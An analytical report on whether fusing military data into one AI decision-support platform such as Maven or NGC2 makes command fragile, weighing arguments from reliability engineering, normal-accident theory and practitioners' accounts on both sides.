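# Centralised AI decision support in war and crisis: does fusing all data into one system make command fragile?

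## What these systems do, and what centralised and brittle mean

An AI decision-support system is software that gathers data, uses AI to interpret it, and gives people findings or options to decide on. Armed forces use such systems to find targets, plan attacks, move supplies and watch for signs of an enemy's next step. Several forces are now moving from separate programs, each with its own screen and data, to a single shared platform. Critics say this makes command fragile, because one error, cyberattack or outage can reach every user. Defenders answer that commanders with scattered data make worse mistakes. Others blame recent failures on hurried staffs and neglected records, and believe the architecture matters less than either side thinks.

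*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces military decision-support systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees; developers now train models on data instead. It argues that debates should name particular systems, because a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions that distinguish these systems. They take in data of all kinds, generate findings suited to each user, let users build their own displays, automate some of the steps that carry out a decision, share one body of knowledge among many people, and connect directly to existing systems so that nobody has to retype data. Much of that list involves moving and sharing data, which can fail even where the AI is good.

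### From a sensor image to an approved strike

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. If a drone films a vehicle beside a building, the video enters Maven alongside satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and written intelligence reports. The journalist Katrina Manson reports that Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites her figure and adds that, according to industry sources, the number has since grown significantly.

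Data fusion means combining reports from several sources into one picture or one estimate. With a picture, such as a map that shows a radar track next to a drone image, the analyst judges whether both come from the same vehicle. If software merges them into a single track, which is an estimate, it has already matched them, and the analyst may never realise that the match was a judgement.

The next step is detection, in which a computer-vision model trained on labelled images searches the video for objects it can classify. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes a display that outlines potential targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. An analyst then confirms or corrects the model's label.

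A label covers only what an object looks like. Stored records cover what a building is, who uses it and whether anyone may lawfully attack it. The US military keeps these records in an authoritative database, the official record that staffs use to develop targets and that other systems take as correct. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* identifies it as MIDB, a database from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry and whose automated successor, MARS, is years late. According to OODA Loop's *Updating Defense Intelligence Agency's Data Base*, MIDB holds intelligence on foreign forces and infrastructure. CSIS does not describe how Maven draws on MIDB, so outsiders can see less of how a new detection is linked to an old record than of the steps before and after.

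Once the analyst accepts the target, a recommendation algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons to strike it, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that US forces used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran to pick the best-placed unit and to generate courses of action, including the line of attack and the munitions. Since late 2024 a large language model has helped users rank lists of targets and draw up new ones from damage reports. The same sequence can also produce plans that don't involve a strike. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that for a logistics officer, the output would be the units most likely to run short of ammunition and ways to resupply them.

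*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the last step, in which Maven routes the request through the chain of command for people to approve and afterwards stores the damage assessment. The approving officer sees a screen whose contents have passed through every earlier step, and can catch a mistake only by knowing something the screen does not show or by asking for the information to be checked again. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the officer less likely to ask.

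### How Maven spread

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, founded Project Maven in 2017 and put Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, in charge. Its early task was to apply machine learning to drone footage, which the military was collecting faster than analysts could watch it. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested the Maven Smart System in August 2020, and the test went rather badly. By 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting, which it did with far fewer staff than the same work had once needed.

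The number of Maven users has grown steeply since then. It was above 20,000 in May 2025, according to CSIS. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including reserves, on any applicable network; its earlier licence had covered only selected units on one secret-level network, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

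Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven had taken over work previously done "in about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections by hand from one to the next. By September his count was "six, eight, ten" (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). These loose counts probably describe a typical day's work, not an inventory of retired software. The U.S. Army names one older program whose tasks Maven automates, the Command Post Computing Environment. Maven's uses now also extend well beyond targeting, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among the newer ones.

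On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "programme of record" by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. That status makes the programme permanent and gives it a protected line in the multi-year budget. Feinberg also moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to Stanley's office, which the Pentagon has since renamed (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). For 2027 the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network.

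Maven is one of several such systems. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, brings information from previously separate command systems into a common data layer, on which many applications run. Ukraine has adopted Delta, which gathers intelligence from many sources to support military decisions. Israel has adopted Gospel and Lavender, which gather it to support targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group Delta, Gospel and Lavender with Maven but say the systems differ substantially.

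### Four things that can be centralised

"Centralised" may mean that a system's data sit in one store or reach everyone through one shared picture. It may also mean that the computing happens in a few places, that everyone depends on the same models and companies, or that a few people hold the authority to decide. These features often go together, and people on both sides of the argument shift from one meaning to another, but a system can have some without the others.

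U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) describes NGC2 as a stack of four layers: transport, infrastructure, data and applications. The data are centralised in the sense that all the applications share the data layer. Yet the layer itself is distributed, and more than 2,500 devices ran on it at one exercise, according to a figure from the defence company Anduril reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anduril wins up to $1.8B Army deal*. NGC2 also has several suppliers. Anduril, Palantir, Raft and Striveworks built the foundation, and the Army hired nine more firms in October 2026 to write applications for it, as Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026) reports. There is less variety in the data layer, which Anduril leads and on which everything else depends.

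Maven is mixed in a different way. At least 21 companies took part in its development with the XVIII Airborne Corps, but one company integrates the whole system. Until 2026, Anthropic was also the only supplier of its language model. After the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor".

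A military can distribute its computing while its units still share the same data and models. Mazol wants government-owned data centres, more computing in the main theatres of war, and computing containers "at the edge for the warfighter". Edge computing means running software and models on equipment that the using unit holds, without a link to a distant centre. A battalion with its own copy of the model can keep working when it loses that link, but its copy will also contain any flaw in the model.

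Authority is the easiest of the four to separate from the others. Western armies officially follow mission command, a doctrine in which commanders state their intent and subordinates decide how to carry it out. A shared picture of the battlefield can support that doctrine, because a captain who sees what the general sees needs fewer instructions. It can also tempt the general to run the captain's battle. Maven's software allows either approach. Probasco notes that it can restrict data and adapt the display by role and clearance, and doctrine and orders still determine who may approve what.

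The old arrangement was not simply decentralised, either. Data lay scattered across many tools, but targeting staffs already leaned on one official record.

### Stopping, and being wrong while appearing to work

A system that stops working is a nuisance and in battle could be a disaster, but its users notice. The screen freezes or the link drops, and they turn to radios, paper or a neighbouring unit. After the Army tested NGC2 in the Californian desert in July 2026, its leaders conceded that the hardware had performed poorly in the heat.

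A system can also be wrong without any part of it failing. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describes such a case at Minab in Iran. The official database still listed a naval facility at what had become a school. An analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the database. Users would have seen nothing unusual on their screens.

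Some errors fall between the two. Soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) caution in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that operators cannot always see such a decline. To notice it, they need something to compare the output with, such as the known positions of practice targets in an exercise. In war, they may not have this until after the strike.

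The remedies differ as well. A second server protects against a stoppage, whereas a second copy of a wrong record just repeats the mistake.

In this report, a system is brittle if its performance drops sharply when conditions move slightly outside those it was built for. The opposite is graceful degradation, in which a system loses function gradually and predictably as parts fail. For example, imagine two detectors that are each right 95 percent of the time in clear air. In light haze, one drops to 90 percent and the other to 55. The second is brittle, but testing both only in clear air would not reveal the difference.

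### Distribution shift and calibration

When a machine-learning model appears to work but is wrong, the cause is usually distribution shift. Let *x* be an input, such as an overhead image, and *y* the true answer, such as "flooded" or "not flooded". The training examples come from a probability distribution P_train(*x*, *y*), and the cases the model is used on come from P_use(*x*, *y*). Distribution shift means that P_train ≠ P_use. Developers normally report a model's average error on held-out examples from P_train. Unless the two distributions are related in some way, a low error on those examples guarantees nothing about the error under P_use.

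The distribution of inputs, P(*x*), can change while the relationship between input and answer, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. Probasco and colleagues illustrate this with software that detects flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is very different, even though what counts as a flooded building is the same.

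The frequency of each class of object, P(*y*), can change while the appearance of objects within each class, P(*x* | *y*), stays the same. For example, suppose a detector flags 90 percent of military trucks and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian ones. If half the trucks in the training data are military, about 95 percent of its flags are correct. In a city where one truck in a hundred is military, the detector still flags the same share of each type. Out of 10,000 trucks, it flags 90 of the 100 military ones and 495 of the 9,900 civilian ones, so only about 15 percent of its flags are correct.

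The relationship between input and answer, P(*y* | *x*), can also change, so that the same input calls for a different answer. Models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. The same month and sales history no longer implied the same demand. In a real war all these changes may happen at once, and an enemy has good reason to cause them.

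A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the cases to which it gives confidence *c*, a fraction *c* should turn out correct, for every value of *c*. Shift can destroy this match. If the truck detector learned in training to attach 95 percent confidence to its flags, it will keep doing so in the city, where only 15 percent of them are correct. A calibrated model can still be unhelpful. Software that gave every truck in that city a 1 percent chance of being military would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone choose between them.

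### Failures that parts share

A single point of failure is a part whose loss stops the whole system, such as the only cable to a data centre. Engineers guard against it with spares, which work well as long as they fail independently. If three servers each fail on 1 percent of days and their failures are unrelated, all three are down together on one day in a million. But if a tenth of each server's failures come from something that hits all three at once, such as a bad software update, all three are down on about one day in a thousand, and adding a fourth server barely helps. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason.

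Evidence has the same weakness. Correlated errors are errors that tend to occur together, so agreement between sources proves less than it seems to. Two vision models trained on the same pictures, for example, may well mistake the same bus for a missile launcher. Double counting means treating one piece of evidence as several because it arrives by several routes. A drone's sighting of that bus might reach headquarters as video, then in an intelligence summary, then in a report from an ally who had read the summary, and appear to be three separate sightings.

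## The case that one fused system makes command fragile

Soldiers, engineers and sociologists have each supplied part of the case against fusing everything into one system, though no single author makes all of it. Put together, it has five premises:

1. When every user draws on the same records and models, a wrong record or a model's error reaches all of them at once.
2. An enemy who once faced many separate systems gains a single target that is worth every effort.
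3. Staffs that work through the system every day lose the skills and habits they would need to work without it.
4. Decisions drift upwards to the people who can see the fused picture.
5. War produces events that no training data contains, and AI handles those events badly.

The conclusion is that command will work well until something unexpected happens, and will then fail suddenly and for everyone.

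### Wars that no data contains

Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) make the fullest argument about unforeseen events, in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*. They discuss command of a whole theatre of war, where a mistake may be impossible to undo. They warn of a "fragility trap", in which a military hands more of its decisions to AI to decide faster, and gets better at handling everything the AI has trained on but worse at coping with anything else.

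Their illustration is a classifier that sorts enemy behaviour into four groups. It compares each new report with past ones and assigns the label of the nearest group, such as "probable attack". If the enemy does something new, the classifier still labels it as one of the four known kinds of behaviour, perhaps with high confidence. An enemy has a strong reason to look for such behaviour, because a good strategy aims for the largest possible shock.

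Simpson and colleagues doubt that frequent retraining, the obvious remedy, is enough. If the sensors don't record what has changed, developers keep updating a wrong model. Simulations could supply examples of wars that haven't happened yet, but they reflect their builders' assumptions about how the enemy will fight.

Simpson and colleagues also ask whether a military should let software order a strike on 99 percent confidence when the other 1 percent could do irreversible strategic harm. Even if the 99 percent is accurate and mistakes are independent, a hundred such decisions carry a 63 percent chance of at least one mistake. Having a person approve each decision may not help much, since people tend to take more risks when they have a confident forecast. In the worst case they describe, two highly automated militaries might stumble into a major war the way trading programs cause a stock-market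 flash crash, by reacting to each other too fast for anyone to step in.

Simpson and colleagues argue against delegating decisions to software, but say little against fusing data. They consider AI that only interprets sensor data less risky, partly because people add context to its output and partly because several specialised algorithms are unlikely to miss the same thing. Using several algorithms gives less protection if their errors are correlated. They also concede that new situations can defeat human commanders, whose knowledge of past wars may mislead them. Their argument therefore needs a comparison of how people and machines handle the same surprise, which a purely theoretical paper cannot provide.

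The proposed remedy is to make the system "antifragile", the writer Nassim Taleb's word for things that gain from shocks. A "chaos team" would feed the AI extreme scenarios until it failed, and developers would then retrain it to handle even harsher ones. Engineers would deliberately break parts of the network to see what happened. Commanders might give AI full control of missile defence, where seconds matter, but would keep the decision to attack for themselves. All this requires a common record of what went wrong and why, which is probably easier to build with shared data.

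### Models that a unit cannot reach

Nichols (2026), a cyber officer in the US Air Force, objects to a different kind of dependence in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. He calls it "remote cognition", in which a unit sends its data to a model running on a supplier's machines or in a distant data centre and waits for the answer. Mission command requires subordinates to keep acting when they lose contact with headquarters, and a unit that relies on a remote model for its thinking can't do that.

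An enemy could cut the link, corrupt the data sent over it or attack the data centre. Nichols says such centres have "huge targets on their backs". The unit's own government could also take the model away. In 2026 federal agencies were ordered to drop Anthropic's models, which Nichols cites as proof that a contract or policy dispute can disable a system before any enemy acts. Suppliers offer versions that run on a customer's own isolated servers, but Nichols thinks this solves only part of the problem, because a government data centre is as useless as a commercial one if the unit can't reach it.

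He would give units models small enough to run on their own equipment. He runs some at home, on six graphics cards and a stack of Mac minis, but admits that running them as a hobby is different from using them in war. This would reduce the danger from an attack on one central system or a broken link to it, but it would not remove shared errors. He notes that one soldier's bad day doesn't affect a thousand others, but a thousand AI agents may all run on the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and a flaw in those weights will affect them all. He also sees a benefit, since developers who find the flaw once can correct every copy.

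Nichols wants more AI in the field, under commanders' control. His article is therefore a case against distant computing and dependence on suppliers. A military could follow his advice and still fuse all its data.

### A captain with the brigade's picture

Major C. Wayne Culbreth, a US Army civil affairs officer who develops AI tools for tactical commanders, makes the argument about who decides in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He is concerned with how NGC2, the Army's new shared command system, affects the captain in charge of a company.

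A brigade commander and a captain may look at almost the same map and video, but the brigade commander has a staff of 150 to interpret them. The captain has a radio operator, an executive officer who is busy with supplies and a first sergeant who is moving the wounded. The captain may also be reading a tablet in a basement under shellfire. In one exercise, artillery soldiers received new NGC2 software on a Sunday night, trained on it on Monday and used it live that afternoon. Culbreth points out that those soldiers had help from fire direction centres and intelligence sections, which a rifle company doesn't have.

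The shared picture also tempts senior officers to interfere. A brigade staff that can watch a company's drone video and type straight into a lieutenant's device will start giving tactical orders from seven kilometres away. Culbreth calls such leaders "general squad leaders" and compares the result with the "methodical battle" of the French army in 1940, which synchronised every level from above and could not react quickly enough. In his account, the captain takes on the work of interpretation but loses control to the brigade.

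Culbreth does not count how often senior officers interfere, and his evidence is mostly doctrine and accounts of the fighting around Pokrovsk in Ukraine. But Matei and Reed (2025) see the same temptation in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, warning that better visibility may lead commanders to hover over every tactical decision. They also think AI could reduce the problem by sending each level of command only what it needs. Culbreth likewise wants software that hides a neighbouring unit's drone feed from a captain until, say, enemy armour there threatens the captain's own mission. He also wants permissions that stop a brigade from giving orders to a platoon. He says he does not want to go back to the old systems.

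The claim about lost skills has the weakest support. Simpson and colleagues mention "diminished human responsibilities" only in passing. Culbreth comes closer when he cites the Army's manual, according to which mission command suffers less from broken communications because subordinates act on their commander's intent. A captain who has spent a year receiving detailed orders through a screen has had little practice at acting on intent, so it is plausible that the skill would fade, but none of these writers tests this.

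### Perrow's normal accidents

An older theory of why complicated systems fail underlies these arguments. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His *Accidents, Normal* describes two properties that together make serious accidents inevitable, although rare.

Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. It is typical of systems in which one component serves several functions and people rely on indirect readings. Tight coupling means that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it, because the process cannot be paused, the steps have a fixed order, and there is little slack. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can replace an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly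 coupled.

At Three Mile Island four things failed, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The combination produced correct but misleading readings, the operators followed their training, and over half the core melted. Perrow called this a "normal accident" because it arose from the nature of the system.

This kind of accident can happen without any part breaking. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs and software each worked as designed, but the software treated a stray signal from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines too early.

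A fused targeting system has some features of a complex system. One database serves many purposes, and the officer who approves a strike sees only indirect evidence of what is on the ground. How tightly coupled the system is depends largely on tempo. A staff with two days to check a list of targets has plenty of slack, but it has almost none when a missile launcher will move in ten minutes. The same software could therefore be fairly safe in one campaign and dangerous in another.

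Perrow also argued that a tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. If the system is complex as well, it needs local control, because only the people closest to the trouble can work out what is happening. Perrow doubted that any organisation could do both, and he found that risky systems usually erred on the side of centralisation. In a later book he applied similar reasoning to targets. According to a review in American Scientist, he wanted societies to decentralise, diversify and add spare capacity so as to "shrink the targets".

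Perrow himself limited what the theory can explain. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) classed Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima as failures of management, which complexity and coupling had made worse but had not caused. By that standard, the strike on the school at Minab, where an old record stayed in the official database, looks more like neglect than a normal accident. Many had also feared that a date error in old software would set off a chain of disasters in the year 2000, but although some computers failed, the failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought, and that his theory applied best to single systems such as a plant or an aircraft. Fusion is a worry partly because it turns many loosely linked systems into something closer to a single one.

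### The forest and its firebreaks

Perrow's theory is verbal. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* offers a mathematical model of a related idea, in which a system designed to withstand expected trouble becomes very sensitive to other kinds.

Imagine a forest on a square grid, in which each square holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands, and the fire burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The forester wants the largest average yield,

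Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩,

where ρ is the share of squares with trees and ⟨f⟩ is the average share that burns. If the forester plants at random, the yield rises with density up to a critical point. Beyond it the trees link up across the whole grid, one spark can burn most of them, and the yield collapses. A forester who knows where sparks usually land can do much better by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks. On a grid of 32 by 32 squares, Carlson and Doyle obtained yields above 0.9.

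The best design puts many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, showed that in two dimensions the area of each patch of trees should be proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the local chance of a spark. Where sparks are a thousand times rarer, the ideal patch is a hundred times larger. This works well until sparks start landing in different places and the large patches burn. A single tree growing in a firebreak also lets fire through, whereas one extra tree in a randomly planted forest makes almost no difference.

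The danger in war may be greater than in the model, because an enemy would aim for the largest patch, while the model's sparks fall at random.

But Carlson and Doyle stress that their model does not represent any specific system, and it fits fused command imperfectly. The well-designed forest is full of barriers, whereas a platform that connects everything to everything is more like the random forest planted too densely, which does worse even under ordinary conditions. A military platform could resemble either one. Moving detections by hand was slow, but it may have acted as a firebreak, because it gave someone a chance to question each one. Developers who automate that step need to decide whether to replace it with another check.

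The fragility also depends on what the designer tries to maximise. When Newman and colleagues gave the forester a strong dislike of very large fires, the average yield on a 128 by 128 grid fell only from 0.904 to 0.888, and the forest no longer suffered total losses. They suspected, but did not prove, that such a forest would also cope better with design errors and changes in where sparks land, and they warned that caution could reduce yield more in other models. A command system that its developers judge only by the time from detection to strike is like a forest planted only for average yield.

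### Whether the conclusion follows

A system can be fragile in one respect and robust in another. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, therefore ask anyone who calls a system fragile or robust to name both the property and the disturbance they mean. The five premises concern different disturbances, and only some have much to do with AI or a central system.

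| Premise | What it depends on | If every unit ran its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reach everyone | Shared records or models; a wrong record needs no AI | Still true if the copies match |
| One target | Concentrated computing or a single supplier, with or without AI | Less true of bombs, still true of malicious software |
| Lost skills | Reliance on any tool | Still true |
| Decisions drift upwards | A shared picture and orders that permit interference | Still true if headquarters can see the unit's screen |
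| Unforeseen events | Machine learning | Still true |

The argument doesn't need all five. Either an unforeseen event or an attack on a single target would be enough to start the trouble. The errors or outages must then spread to every user, because otherwise one unit would fail and the others would carry on. There must also be some reason why people can't recover, such as lost skills or captains who wait for instructions. If staffs could switch to radios and paper within minutes, an outage would only be an interruption. When the system is wrong but appears to work, recovery also depends on whether anyone notices.

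The case also depends on an unstated premise that separate systems would do better. Suppose a hundred units each have their own system, each system is wrong on 1 percent of days, and the errors are independent. On average, one unit is wrong per day. If all hundred units instead share one system that is also wrong on 1 percent of days, the average is still one unit per day, but all hundred are wrong together on one day in a hundred.

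If damage grows in proportion to the number of units that are wrong, the two arrangements are equally good, so a shared system that is even slightly more accurate is better. If damage grows with the square of that number, it averages about 2 a day with separate systems and 100 with the shared one. The shared system would have to be wrong about fifty times less often to be as good. Simpson and colleagues adopt Taleb's definition of fragility, in which damage accelerates in this way.

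The critics' case is much stronger for a false warning of a missile attack, or an outage that hits a whole front during an offensive, than for ordinary targeting errors. In the first two cases, the units that would normally correct or cover for one another fail together. Wrong records of individual buildings mostly cause separate harms, so the benefit of better data could easily outweigh the risk of sharing it.

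### Tight coupling without a centre

Spreading a system out doesn't necessarily make it less fragile. Carlson and Doyle's examples include the electric grid and the internet, neither of which has a single centre. A small fault in the grid can grow into a blackout that costs billions of dollars. The internet easily withstands the loss of a router but is very sensitive to bugs in the software its routers share. Greene reports in Science News that, in a later model by Doyle's team, the internet should adapt even to the loss of its busiest routers, but malicious software could still hijack it.

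Backups can share a fault in the same way. Alderson and Doyle describe the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, when a software error crashed the main flight computer. Control passed to the backup, which had crashed moments earlier because of the same error.

Local decisions can also combine badly. Dulac and colleagues cite the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable each made choices without knowing how those choices would affect the others. Nobody at the centre caused the accident, and someone with a view of the whole might have prevented it.

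Critics of fusion can accept these examples, because their theory supports barriers between parts. Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers separated its parts. Each controller has a sector, strict rules govern how an aircraft passes from one sector to the next, and wide spacing leaves time to correct mistakes. Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, similarly proposed dividing risky systems into units with monitored links between them, and accepted that this would make them less efficient. A battalion that runs its own servers but automatically accepts every track and software update from its neighbours has none of this protection.

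## The case that fusion strengthens command, or is not the cause of failure

Barriers between systems stop corrections as well as errors, and defenders of fusion start from cases where a correction was stopped. The analyst's note about the school at Minab, for example, never reached the commanders. A second group, including retired generals and former intelligence officials, blames the people who keep the records, check the targets and approve the strikes, whatever software they use.

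### Errors that spread and corrections that don't

American targeting staffs did not have the many independent systems that critics compare with a single shared one. MIDB, the official database, supplies both the target lists and the no-strike lists, according to Pentagon doctrine described by the Los Angeles Times. A wrong entry there could therefore reach everyone. At least two systems in which analysts comment on imagery have had no link to the database, so a correction typed into one of them might not reach anyone else. The United States already had the shared errors that critics fear from fusion, and fusion could let it share corrections too. Under the doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, staffs are to share standardised data and not rely on local databases.

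Separate systems also make contradictions hard to notice. One may list a building as a barracks and another as a clinic. Neither entry looks wrong on its own, so an analyst has no reason to compare them without already suspecting something. Software that holds both entries under one building can flag the mismatch. But if it merges them into a single best answer, the contradiction is harder to find than it was in separate systems.

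Out-of-date copies cause similar trouble. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how staffs planning air strikes have kept their target lists in Excel and PowerPoint. At practically every command the two researchers visited, somebody joked that Microsoft Office was the main weapon system. In theory everyone can edit one master copy on a shared drive, but classification rules and poor communications often force each command to work on its own copy and reconcile the differences later. If new intelligence moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner using yesterday's copy could still send aircraft to bomb it.

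Every transfer by hand is another chance to lose a correction. If a correction has to pass through eight systems in a row, and staff carry it across correctly 98 percent of the time at each step, it reaches the last system with probability

0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85.

One entry in a shared store, made with the same care, would reach the planner 98 percent of the time. Copying a record may still help stop errors from spreading if the person doing it has the time and information to question the record, but many of these transfers are clerical.

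### Ammunition and air tasking

In their July 2026 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco look at two jobs in which scattered data causes delay.

The first is keeping artillery supplied. Somebody has to forecast how many shells the guns will fire, find out how many they have left, order more and arrange the trucks. Units report their stocks and their needs for up to 72 hours ahead, but these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Logistics officers then coordinate by voice, email and chat, and build the order by hand. Maven already holds the planned targets, which are the basis for the forecast. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose adding data on stocks, depots and vehicles, and a live map of usable roads. The software could then keep a draft order up to date for a commander to send, and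 produce a delivery plan in minutes.

The second job is planning air strikes, which follows a 72-hour cycle dating from the Vietnam War. One of the researchers watched General Tommy Franks grow frustrated with this cycle during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when he wanted a few dozen known targets hit sooner.

| Stage | Hours before the day's flying | What planners do now | What the proposed system would do |
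|---|---|---|---|
| Target list | 60 to 36 | Build and rank the list in spreadsheets and slides | Keep one current list for every command |
| Weapons | 48 to 18, together with allocation | Choose weapons and ask units what they have available | Show what each unit has, while people still choose |
| Allocation | 48 to 18, together with weapons | Assign aircraft and supporting flights to missions | Calculate a schedule in minutes for people to review |
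| Orders | 18 to 12 | Work out call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling | Draft the orders for approval |

Planners lock the target list 36 hours ahead because one late addition can pull aircraft and tankers away from missions all over the schedule. Software can recalculate the whole schedule quickly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think allocation might take a few hours, compared with the 12 to 18 that a 2005 Air Force dissertation implies.

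Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider the algorithms the easier part, since delivery companies such as UPS and FedEx solve similar problems every day. The data is harder to get. For example, a target might call for four missiles of a particular type, and a squadron might have two aircraft that can each carry two. Unless the system also records whether the available pilots are qualified to fire that missile, somebody has to contact the squadron and ask. They therefore call centralising such information "the essential prerequisite" for these tools. Units often resist centralising it, partly because they fear that others will misread their data or find mistakes in it.

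This argument supports centralising data, but not computing, suppliers or authority. The researchers quote an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for "federated data catalogs", in which each part of the military lists the data it holds and how others can access it.

Neither proposed system exists yet, so the savings are estimates. The comparison with delivery companies is also too favourable, because no enemy bombs their depots or feeds them false stock figures. Still, the case for fusion is probably stronger in logistics than in targeting, because a battery that receives too few shells will notice and complain, while a staff may not learn that it bombed the wrong building until afterwards.

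### One log and one correction

A shared platform should also make mistakes easier to trace. After a bad strike, an investigator needs to know which record the planner saw, how old it was, what the software recommended and who approved the strike. If the work passed through eight or nine systems, some of the answers may be in emailed spreadsheets. A single platform can record every step under one target number, with times from one clock.

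When everyone uses one system, developers can also add a missing check for all users at once. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A person familiar with the work told the newspaper that the function had already caught some anomalies. With separate tools, someone would have had to change each one or persuade every staff to adopt a new procedure.

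Some officers who use Maven want central management to avoid duplicated work. In *The Brain of the Battlefield*, Blanco (2026) reports that the US Army's V Corps found an aviation brigade, a cavalry regiment and an artillery brigade each developing their own uses of AI. Major Jeffrey Wilson, an analyst at the corps, wants to centralise these efforts so that good ideas spread. He also warns that a system set up without regard to how a unit operates may give it inconsistent results, which is a danger when one design has to suit everyone.

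These benefits depend on people working inside the platform. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's proposed air-planning system would let users export data to spreadsheets and slides, but later corrections wouldn't reach those copies. Several senior headquarters avoid this problem by briefing directly from Maven's screens. Logs also can't prove that anyone checked properly, because they can record that an officer approved a target after nine seconds but not whether the officer thought about it.

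### Twenty people and two thousand

Defenders often claim that 20 people with Maven can do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. The figure comes from Probasco's study of the XVIII Airborne Corps. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The study reported that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in American history.

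Probasco was studying how the military built the software, and does not say which measure of performance the corps matched. It could be the number of targets processed in a day, the time from detection to firing, or something else. The two headcounts may not be comparable either, because the Iraq cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, some of whom may have worked outside it, while the figure of 20 excludes the engineers and contractors who supported the corps's cell. The Iraq cell was also working in a war, whereas the corps's exercises progressed from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets, which are not hidden among civilians.

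Later accounts have changed the claim. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022, while CSIS dates it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. Breaking Defense reports that Frank Whitworth, as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the corps could "match and even exceed" the old cell. Tech Brew described the 2,000 staff as intelligence analysts and applied the comparison to the war with Iran. Hvylya, citing The Economist, gives a more modest figure. Joe O'Callaghan, the colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, said that staff had planned an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, rather than a hundredth. Both figures could be right, because planning a war and running a targeting cell are different jobs, but the size of the saving depends heavily on what people count.

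Large savings in labour are plausible even if the exact ratio is not. They don't show that the smaller team chose targets more accurately, or that it could keep working under attack. The ratio is also a rough measure of dependence on Maven, because if it stops, 20 people can't do by hand what 2,000 used to do. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves warn that pressure to use fewer people and less time could leave a military less resilient when its system fails.

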